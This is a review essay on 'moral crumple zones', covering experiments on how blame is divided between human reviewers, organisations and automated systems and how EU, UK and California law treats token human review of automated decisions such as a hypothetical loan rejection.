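In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that human operators protect the technology when they take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

The first of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor vessel, and misleading readings made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

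In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

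Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the vehicle's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technician could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents also became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. Kim's rejection would produce no dramatic footage, and the misread payslip could go unnoticed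 for months, so in these respects the case is closer to the Therac-25 than to the Uber crash.

These cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is, because Elish chose them to illustrate it. They also can't show how much blame the airline or the power company would have received if no human had been involved. As a prediction about human review, the idea has two parts:

*B*(reviewer) > *C*(reviewer)

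*B*(organisation, with reviewer) < *B*(organisation, without reviewer)

Here *B* is the blame people assign and *C* is the blame that the reviewer's actual control would justify. The developer can replace the organisation in the second line. Researchers can test the second line in an experiment by adding or removing the reviewer. Testing the first line also requires a view about how much blame a given amount of control deserves, which people can reasonably disagree about.

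### Dividing blame or rating each party

The second line also depends on how researchers ask about blame. If participants must divide 100 points among everyone involved, any points for a reviewer must come from someone else, so adding a reviewer will usually make the organisation look less guilty. Participants who rate each party on its own scale can blame the reviewer without blaming the organisation any less.

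Suppose people rate the bank's blame at 70 out of 100 and the developer's at 50. When a reviewer is added, they rate the reviewer's blame at 60 and leave the other two ratings unchanged. If the same people had to divide a fixed total of blame in these proportions, the bank's share would fall from 58% to 39%. The researchers might then conclude that the reviewer had shielded the bank, even though people blamed it as much as before.

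All the experiments below that measure blame for more than one party use a separate rating for each. A higher rating for one party therefore does not automatically lower another's, which makes a fall in the organisation's or the machine's rating more informative.

### Supervised cars

For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and their colleagues (2020) had participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who monitored the first and could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, both on 100-point scales, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The machine's rating referred either to the car or to the company that made it.

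The driver who made a mistake received more blame. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's blame rating, while being human rather than a machine made no reliable difference. In one scenario, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. A reviewer who overturns a correct decision is in the same position as this secondary driver, so on this evidence, people would justifiably blame the reviewer.

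In the other scenario, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. This is closer to the case of the employee who approves Kim's wrong rejection. Both drivers made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine, whether the human was the primary or the secondary driver. The table shows how much blame the machine received in this scenario.

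| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Study | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | None | 2 | 75.6 |
| Machine | Human | 2 | 59.5 |
| Human | Machine | 2 | 48.5 |
| Machine | Machine | 1 | 68.0 |
| Machine | Human | 1 | 57.2 |
| Human | Machine | 1 | 53.4 |

Adding a human supervisor to a fully automated car therefore lowered the machine's rating by 16 points (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 20.3), although the machine had made the same mistake. This is good evidence for the second line of the prediction, but not that people divide a fixed amount of blame. The published regression implies that the human supervisor in the second study scored roughly 70, so the two ratings add up to about 130, compared with 76 for the machine alone.

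The first study suggests that this effect depends on the second driver being human. A machine received 11 points less blame when its supervisor was a human than when its supervisor was another machine. However, the same company presumably made both machines, and participants may have blamed the company more because it had failed twice.

Awad and colleagues repeated the comparison between human and machine in five studies, and the size of the difference varied a great deal.

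| Study | People in the comparison | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The fifth study has the best sample, a representative one of Americans, and its difference of 2.6 points (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 4.3) is too small to matter much. The paper's title is accurate, but the bias in this study was much smaller than in the first two. The last two studies also left out the fully automated car, so they can't confirm that a human supervisor protects the manufacturer.

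Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that machine drivers received more blame than human drivers across different situations. People could still judge a machine's mistake less harshly when a human should have prevented the crash.

#### Blame beyond the driver's control

The humans in those studies could have prevented the death, so blaming them was not obviously unfair. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, came closer to testing the first line of the prediction. They told 250 people about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying full attention, using the entertainment system, or letting their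 mind wander. Participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to intervene, and then how responsible the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer were, each on a 100-point scale.

Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. They rated distracted drivers 31 points lower for awareness, and the published coefficients imply that they thought these drivers were about 23 points less able to avoid the crash. Yet they rated distracted drivers 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and a driver's perceived ability had no detectable effect on responsibility ratings. They rated the vehicle about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Distraction did not change those gaps, so participants also put most of the blame on attentive drivers.

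Beckers and colleagues think that responsibility should not exceed ability, and by that standard the public blames drivers too much. But participants may have blamed distracted drivers for becoming distracted, since their job was to watch the road. Participants treated drivers whose minds wandered much like those who read the news, although a wandering mind is a weaker reason for blame. Still, supervising drivers have accepted a duty to pay attention, and people may hold them to it even when it is hard to fulfil. Porter and colleagues would question the duty itself, because in their framework a role should demand only what a person can achieve in practice. One unrealistic demand they cite is taking over instantly from an automated vehicle.

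The result suggests that people might blame a bank employee with four hundred files to clear for missing the misread payslip, even if they accept that the employee had no chance of spotting it. But the car scenarios presented the distraction as the driver's own lapse, not as a result of long periods of supervision. People might be more forgiving if they learned that the bank had set an impossible workload.

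The experiment tests only half of the crumple zone idea. The low rating for the manufacturer is suggestive, but every version had a human driver, so the results can't show whether the driver's presence reduced the manufacturer's blame.

### Bail, hiring and hospital decisions

Decisions about liberty, jobs and health resemble Kim's case more than car crashes do, but the experiments on them provide less evidence about reviewers. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail, each with about 200 Americans. Participants read about eight real defendants from Florida, whether the court had granted them bail, and whether they later committed another crime. In the first experiment, either an AI or a human adviser made a recommendation, and the judge always followed it. In the second, either an AI or a human judge made the decision.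 Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the adviser or decision-maker on a scale from −3 to 3.

The table shows how much higher the human scored than the AI.

| Statement | Deciders | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Has the authority to achieve the aim of the bail decision | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Has the necessary skills | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Should justify the decision or advice | −0.02 | 0.17 |
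| Caused the outcome | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Should receive blame | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Should compensate those harmed | −0.05 | 0.12 |

Only the differences in authority, skills and advisers' duty to justify themselves are significant, and the last is small. Lima and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their questions could detect differences in blame, since participants assigned about a point less when the recommendation or decision was to deny bail than when it was to grant it. So people seem to have blamed the AI about as much as a human, although they thought it had less authority and skill. This would put the AI in a crumple zone too, if the term means getting more blame than one's control warrants.

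These results provide almost no evidence about whether blame shifts to a reviewer. Participants rated only the adviser in the first experiment and only the decision-maker in the second. They did not rate the judge who accepted the AI's bad advice, who was the person most like the bank employee who approves Kim's rejection. They also did not rate the company that built the system or the court that chose to use it.

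Participants agreed most strongly that advisers and decision-makers should justify themselves, and least strongly that they should be blamed or pay compensation. When a decision goes wrong, people may therefore want an explanation more than they want someone to blame. Participants also expected the AI to explain itself, so they did not think only a human could answer for a decision.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, measured blame for the organisation as well. In three studies with 1,153 people in total, an AI either turned down a job applicant named Taylor or classed Taylor as a non-urgent patient in an emergency room. Participants separately rated blame for the AI, its developer, and the company or hospital that used it, from 0 to 6. In some versions, the AI gave Taylor's sex or race as its reason. In the hospital versions, Taylor either received medication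 after a long wait or died.

When the AI gave a discriminatory reason, blame rose most for the developer and also rose for the organisation, but hardly changed for the AI. When the patient died, blame rose most for the hospital. People who explained that the machine was at fault blamed it much more, but they did not blame the hospital or company any less, and they blamed the developer slightly more. So people do not automatically excuse an organisation when they find something else to blame. They might also still blame the organisation when they can blame a human reviewer, but no version of the scenarios included one.

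In 194 answers, participants either volunteered that someone should have been overseeing the AI or wrote that the organisation using it was to blame. These participants blamed the organisation about 0.45 points more than others did and the developer about 0.36 points less. The result is partly circular, because anyone who wrote that the organisation was to blame would naturally give it a high blame rating. But it may also mean that people see the lack of a reviewer as the organisation's failing, in which case adding one would remove a reason to blame it.

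*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) found that people were less outraged by sex discrimination in hiring when an algorithm caused it than when a person did. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible, largely because they did not think an algorithm was motivated by prejudice. Each participant judged either a person or an algorithm, so nobody had to divide blame between the two. If the finding carries over to reviewed decisions, a company whose recruiter approves a sexist recommendation could face more anger than one whose algorithm rejects women by itself, since people might suspect the recruiter of prejudice. This would be the opposite of a crumple zone, in which the human shields the company from blame. But the experiments did not test human review of an algorithm, and people may see a recruiter who merely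 fails to notice the bias as careless rather than prejudiced.

### Doctors who accept or reject advice from AI

What a reviewer does may matter as much as whether there is one, and researchers have studied this mostly with mock jurors in medical malpractice cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave a representative sample of 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not improve their judgment of the doctor in the same way.

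Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They considered the radiologist more culpable if an AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein warned that missing something an AI correctly finds could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. The judgement is understandable, since a correct warning gives the radiologist a better chance of avoiding the mistake.

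But ignoring one flag is hardly negligent if the AI flags half of all healthy scans. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, telling participants the AI's error rates made them judge a radiologist who had disagreed with it less harshly. Jurors who aren't told the error rates may assume that the AI is more reliable than it is, especially when they know that it was right in the case they are judging.

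Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable for a mistake when the AI had made the same mistake than when the two had disagreed. Awad and colleagues mention a suspicion that some judges rely heavily on risk scores so that they will seem less responsible if a released defendant commits a crime. They note that in one such case, public attention focused on the algorithm rather than the judge. Here the technology protected the human from blame, which is the reverse of what Elish describes.

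#### The incentive to agree

If reviewers know how others will judge them, the asymmetry gives them a reason to approve whatever the system recommends. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the system is right. Let *a* be the chance that people will find the reviewer at fault for accepting a wrong result, and *d* the chance that they will do so for rejecting a right one. The reviewer's risk of being found at fault is

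accept: (1 − *p*) × *a*

reject: *p* × *d*

Rejecting the result is safer only if *p* is below *a* ÷ (*a* + *d*). When people judge both mistakes equally harshly, the threshold is 0.5, and the safer choice is whichever answer seems more likely to be right. If *a* is 50% and *d* is 75%, the threshold falls to 0.4. A reviewer who thinks the system has a 45% chance of being right would still be safer agreeing with it.

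This is a simple model, and conscientious reviewers care about more than their own exposure. In lending, though, the incentive may be stronger than these figures imply. Kim would have to discover the misread payslip before anyone could fault the employee for accepting the rejection, but if an employee overrides the system to grant a loan and the borrower defaults, the override is on record. This incentive would lead to token review, even by competent employees with enough time.

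#### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

A follow-up to the radiology experiment suggests a remedy. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), doctors then gave the patient a stroke drug that worsened the undetected bleeding and caused irreversible damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

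Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of the mock jurors found the radiologist at fault after a single reading and 53% after a double reading. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. A double reading could remove almost all of the incentive to defer to the system, because lowering *d* from 75% to 53%, with *a* still at 50%, raises the threshold from 0.40 to about 0.49.

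The outcome was identical in both versions, so jurors were responding to how the radiologist had worked. This fits Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that participants preferred a person who always carries out their own analysis. But in the double reading, the radiologist both looked at the scan twice and did the first reading independently of the AI. A version with two readings after the AI's result would show whether jurors valued the independence or just the extra effort. Either could explain their response, even though the double reading was no more accurate in this case.

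A bank could copy the procedure by having its loan officers record their own view of an application before the system reveals its score. This might also make the review more substantive, because people who form a judgement first are less likely to be swayed by an AI's wrong assessment. But every file takes longer, which reduces the efficiency gained from automation.

The patient in this case sued the radiologist, and the reported results cover only the radiologist's fault. They don't show whether jurors who excused the radiologist blamed the hospital or the AI's maker instead, or saw the injury as bad luck. Mock jurors who read a summary also don't hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors.

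### How responsible reviewers feel

Reviewers may see the situation differently from the people who blame them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten short videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for example in bad weather, and had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. They could also reject all the actions, but did so less than 2% of the time. In the final round, every action led to a crash.

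Participants who could only approve the AI's single selection or refuse to act felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six options. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Having six options rather than two made no detectable difference, so having some real choice was apparently enough for people to feel responsible.

Some of the difference may come from how many drones participants had crashed rather than how many options they had. Before the last round, the AI never greyed out the correct action, so people with only one option made better decisions than everyone else. By the time they answered the questions about responsibility, the other groups had crashed more drones through their own choices, which may have made them feel worse. An experiment in which all groups had the same number of crashes could separate the two explanations.

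Responsibility did not clearly shift from the overseers to the AI or its developer. Participants also rated the responsibility of each on separate seven-point scales. Ratings for the developer did not differ between groups, but the findings for the AI are inconsistent. The abstract reports no change in the AI's responsibility, while the results include a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. If the abstract is right, giving overseers less choice made them feel less responsible without making them hold the AI or its developer more responsible.

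Like the drone overseers, a bank employee who must clear hundreds of files could formally reject any of the system's recommendations. But an employee who sees approval as the only practical option may feel little responsibility for the result. The supervised-car experiments suggest that the public would hold the employee responsible anyway. In that case, the employee would take the blame for the bank's mistakes but feel little need to prevent them.

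### An accountable organisation or someone to blame

An organisation can use a reviewer to become more accountable or to avoid accountability. The reviewer can give Kim reasons for the decision, correct the payslip and report the fault so that the bank repairs its software. Or the bank can apologise for an employee's error, retrain the employee and leave the software as it is. A bank without a reviewer can also avoid accountability by blaming its algorithm. Lima and colleagues mention the term "agency laundering" for this practice and cite Facebook's response when its advertising system created antisemitic categories.

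The best evidence that a reviewer protects an organisation is the 16-point drop in blame for the automated car when it had a human supervisor. But a driver is usually the car company's customer, whereas Kim's reviewer works for the bank. People who blame the employee for approving the rejection may see this as blaming the bank. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed supervisors for what their subordinates did, and the law often holds employers liable on the same principle. A reviewer would therefore probably protect the bank less than a driver protects a carmaker. The reviewer could still protect it somewhat, since the Uber backup driver was also there on the company's behalf, and the police chief suspected the driver first.

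How people hear about the mistake probably matters too. When Beckers and colleagues described a driver's lapse of attention, participants blamed the driver. When Wuttke and colleagues described a government that had laid off its auditors until the last of them became a rubber stamp, participants lost trust in the government. In both cases, a human was formally in charge but unable to do the job properly, but only Wuttke and colleagues told participants that the organisation had caused the problem. The studies' questions and settings differed too much for a firm conclusion. Still, a token reviewer may shield a bank from blame only until people learn that the reviewer had too many files to read.

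An experiment could test this with Kim's rejection. Some participants would read that the system misread the payslip and no one checked it, others that an employee reviewed the file carefully but missed the error, and others that the employee missed it because the bank allowed ten seconds per file. Participants would rate how much they blame the employee, the bank and the developer separately, and say who should explain the mistake and who should pay for it. If the reviewer is mainly a scapegoat, the bank should receive less blame in both versions with a reviewer than in the one without. If people see the reviewer as part of the bank's own responsibility, the bank should receive less blame only after the careful review, and the ten-second review might bring it more blame than having no reviewer.

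The questions about explanation and payment are important because blame alone doesn't show whether an organisation is accountable or just lucky. People might blame a bank less because it made an honest effort to check its decisions, but still expect it to explain the error and compensate Kim. That would be a reasonable response to substantive review. It would be more worrying if they also stopped expecting anything from the bank once they knew the employee's name.

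## Legal tests and deployed systems

Several sets of legal rules treat a decision with a token reviewer as if no person had taken part, so it matters who the reviewer was, what training they had and what they looked at. A court can ask the bank for these details about the employee who signed off Kim's rejection, while a participant in an experiment can only imagine them.

### Token review in European data protection law

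Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Official EU guidance treats the article as a general prohibition, so it protects even applicants who have never heard of it. A bank can still fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

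Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The guidance, which AEPD repeats, states that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Hiring someone just to press "confirm" would therefore not be enough. Organisations should also record how much a person is involved, and at what stage, when they assess a system's data protection risks. A regulator can ask for that record, but Kim would not normally see it.

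Under this test, if a loan officer properly examines Kim's file, the decision falls outside Article 22 and Kim loses the article's right to contest it. An applicant with a substantive reviewer therefore has fewer rights under the article than an applicant with none. Yet the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued an appeal at least as much when a human had already been involved, which suggests that people may want more than one careful human review.

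In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the article by pointing to a loan officer who nearly always follows the score.

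Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between the member states then appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their position in October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they were heading into negotiations on the final text. The existing article applies until those negotiations produce a law.

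### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that judge creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits.

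These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for such systems, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards for compliance. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it has since updated.

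The rules also exempt high-risk systems already in use before the start date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If Kim's bank installs its lending software in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, Article 14 may never apply to it.

### Britain and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how much it relied on profiling to reach the decision. Ministers can issue regulations that specify what counts as meaningful.

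The main change is to what happens when a review fails the test. A British bank may now fully automate most significant decisions, as long as it informs applicants and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records. So a bank with a token reviewer breaks the law only if it doesn't provide these safeguards. The ICO wrote in guidance on the earlier law that the safeguards "cannot be token gestures" either, so an appeal reviewer who simply repeats the system's answer would not satisfy them.

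California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition of human involvement. A person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From January 2027, businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions without this involvement must notify people in advance and let them opt out. In many cases, they can offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead of the opt-out. Kim might not benefit, since the state's privacy law largely exempts data that banks handle under federal financial privacy rules.

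| Rules | What the reviewer needs | What follows if the review is token | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision; considers all relevant data | The decision counts as solely automated and needs one of the three exceptions | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training and authority; a system built so that they can understand and override it | The organisation may face a fine | Starts in December 2027 for lending, hiring and benefits |
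| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | The decision counts as solely automated and the safeguards apply | In force |
| California regulations | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of other relevant information, authority to change the decision | Notice, plus an opt-out or a human appeal | Duties start in January 2027 |

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of decisions that a reviewer must overturn. A court therefore has to use other evidence to decide whether a reviewer actually examined the decisions.

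### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's decisions to permanently close several drivers' accounts were solely automated. Uber had accused the drivers, who worked in Britain and Portugal, of fraud. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that employees in a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

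The appeal court disagreed. Uber had not shown what qualifications or level of knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. The drivers had received standardised messages with little detail about what they had supposedly done. On this evidence, the court found that human involvement in the decisions was not much more than "a purely symbolic act" and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the automated decision-making.

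Two people can both approve a result without examining it, so Uber's rule that two employees must agree was not enough, though it sounds more demanding than most companies' review. The court did not establish that the employees had failed to read the files. Uber lost because it could not show that they had done more than approve the result. The difficulty of proving what reviewers did therefore falls on the organisation, which can keep records of their work, rather than on the driver, who can't see any of it.

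The court treated the absence of a conversation, which a driver can easily notice, as a sign of token review. This is also relevant to perceived fairness, because some participants in Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment wanted a chance to discuss the case with a person.

The case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was simpler. Ola automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it considered invalid, and it could not identify anyone who had taken part in those decisions. The court also treated Ola's fraud probability scores, which influenced the work drivers received, as automated decisions.

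### How professionals use an AI's advice

The legal tests assume that a competent person with authority and the relevant information will catch at least some of a system's mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how researchers at the European Commission tested this assumption for discrimination.

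The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each did sums for five minutes, then received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" model left out both characteristics.

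Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. They earned more if an applicant they chose did more sums or returned more money. The researchers warned those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is more warning than most reviewers get.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and calculate that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

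That was still enough to pass on the discrimination. Without advice, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men, and Italian applicants also did worse. The fair model removed the gender difference but not the nationality bias.

It may seem strange that advice people mostly ignored could reverse the direction of their bias. Suppose that a reviewer adopts the model's choice in a share *a* of cases and otherwise follows their own judgement. When a man and a woman compete, the woman's chance of selection is

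*W* = *a* × *W*(model) + (1 − *a*) × *W*(own)

In an invented example, a reviewer alone would choose the woman 52% of the time, and the model would choose her 30% of the time. If the reviewer adopts the model's choice in only one case in five, the woman is chosen about 48% of the time (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 52%). A model's consistent bias against women can therefore outweigh a reviewer's slight preference for them. To protect women, the reviewer would need a lower *a* for the discriminatory model than for the fair one, but the professionals showed no such difference.

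These participants would probably have passed the legal tests, because they had relevant experience and complete authority, saw the same information as the model and often departed from its advice. A high override rate therefore does not guarantee that a review protects anyone. Participants in the Swiss forecasting experiment also changed most of the estimates without making them more accurate.

Choosing between anonymous strangers on the basis of six characteristics is still very different from reading a loan file. In follow-up interviews, participants thought they contributed most by assessing a person's particular circumstances, which they could not do in the experiment. They also wanted guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first, which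 suggests that employees may not protect applicants from their employer's software.

#### Dutch civil servants

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in which participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the first, 605 Dutch citizens took on a decision-making role open to members of the public. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and it conflicted with other evidence. The second experiment involved 904 citizens, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants.

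This finding doesn't rule out rubber-stamping. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by comparing responses to advice from an algorithm with responses to advice from a person. An official who approved everything, whatever its source, would show no automation bias on this measure. The finding counts against the idea that officials defer more to algorithms than to people, but they may still defer too much to advice in general.

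The second experiment also varied the ethnic background of the person concerned. Participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about that person's group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. If reviewers do the same, they will correct some of a system's mistakes but leave those that hurt people who already face prejudice. An applicant from such a group would have good reason to think human review made a decision less fair.

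The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more aware of discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because there was no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may always have been more careful than the citizens in the second experiment, or they may just have been more careful about how they answered a survey on this subject.

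### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

The weak performance of reviewers is central to Green's (2022) argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 documents, including laws, bills and official guidance, that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require human input to be meaningful.

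Green argues that most research shows that people are unreliable at all of these tasks. So if a rule permits an agency to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it, and the person can't do so effectively, the rule makes a faulty system acceptable without fixing it. Agencies and software companies then point to the human as a safeguard and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

The second step is partly a claim about perception, and Waldman and Martin's survey on legitimacy gives it some support. If one sentence about an overseer can make a government algorithm seem more legitimate, a law requiring overseers everywhere might well reassure the public about systems that don't deserve trust.

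The best reply to Green, who judges oversight mainly by whether it improves decisions, is that people may have a right to it for other reasons. A driver accused of fraud can give a reviewer information the software didn't have, and can demand reasons from someone who can give them. Review could provide both even if it made decisions no more accurate on average. The rules also give people legal grounds to challenge decisions. The Uber drivers obtained information about their dismissals because the law distinguishes symbolic from real human involvement. If European law had regulated only the software's accuracy, Uber's token review would have been irrelevant, and the drivers would have had to challenge a system they could not inspect.

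This reply works better for appeals than for routine sign-off. An employee who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without contacting anyone provides neither new information nor reasons, so Green's objection still applies. The reply also depends on people going to court, which took the drivers years and the support of a union.

Green would keep human oversight, but would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. This evidence would expose a token reviewer before the system affected anyone, while Article 22 usually does so afterwards, if at all. The two approaches are compatible, since an agency could test its reviewers in advance and still give each person a right to be heard.

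### Quarantine decisions in China's Health Code

Most research on perceived fairness comes from democracies, where people may expect an official to be more humane than a machine. *Power in the Loop*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, examines the Health Code app used in China during the COVID-19 pandemic. The app gave each user a colour based on their estimated risk of infection. A green code let them move about freely, and a red one could mean quarantine. Software assessed the risk, but officials could also intervene.

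The researchers asked how people judged a quarantine decision when those people were confident that they posed no risk. The final decision came either from a big-data model alone or from an algorithm and human officials together. Respondents were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials had taken part. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for trust in local and central government.

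Women, ethnic minorities and people with rural household registration, which brings fewer rights in Chinese cities, were especially likely to see the fully automated decision as more legitimate. Members of the Communist Party were more likely to prefer human involvement. The researchers think the disadvantaged groups expected officials to discriminate against them, while party members could hope to benefit from personal connections. Like Miller and Keiser's experiment with red-light cameras, the result suggests that people who expect prejudice from officials may prefer a machine.

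People in China had particular reasons to distrust officials with access to the app. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 bank customers who posed no health risk. Many of them wanted to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. In this case, officials abused their ability to intervene, and a system that they could not alter would have prevented it.

The political system may not be the whole explanation. Respondents believed the quarantine decision was wrong, and people may expect an official to notice an obvious mistake that software would miss. An official who confirms the mistake would then seem more unreasonable than the software that made it. That could happen in any country, and it is hard to know how much authoritarian rule contributes without the same experiment in a democracy.

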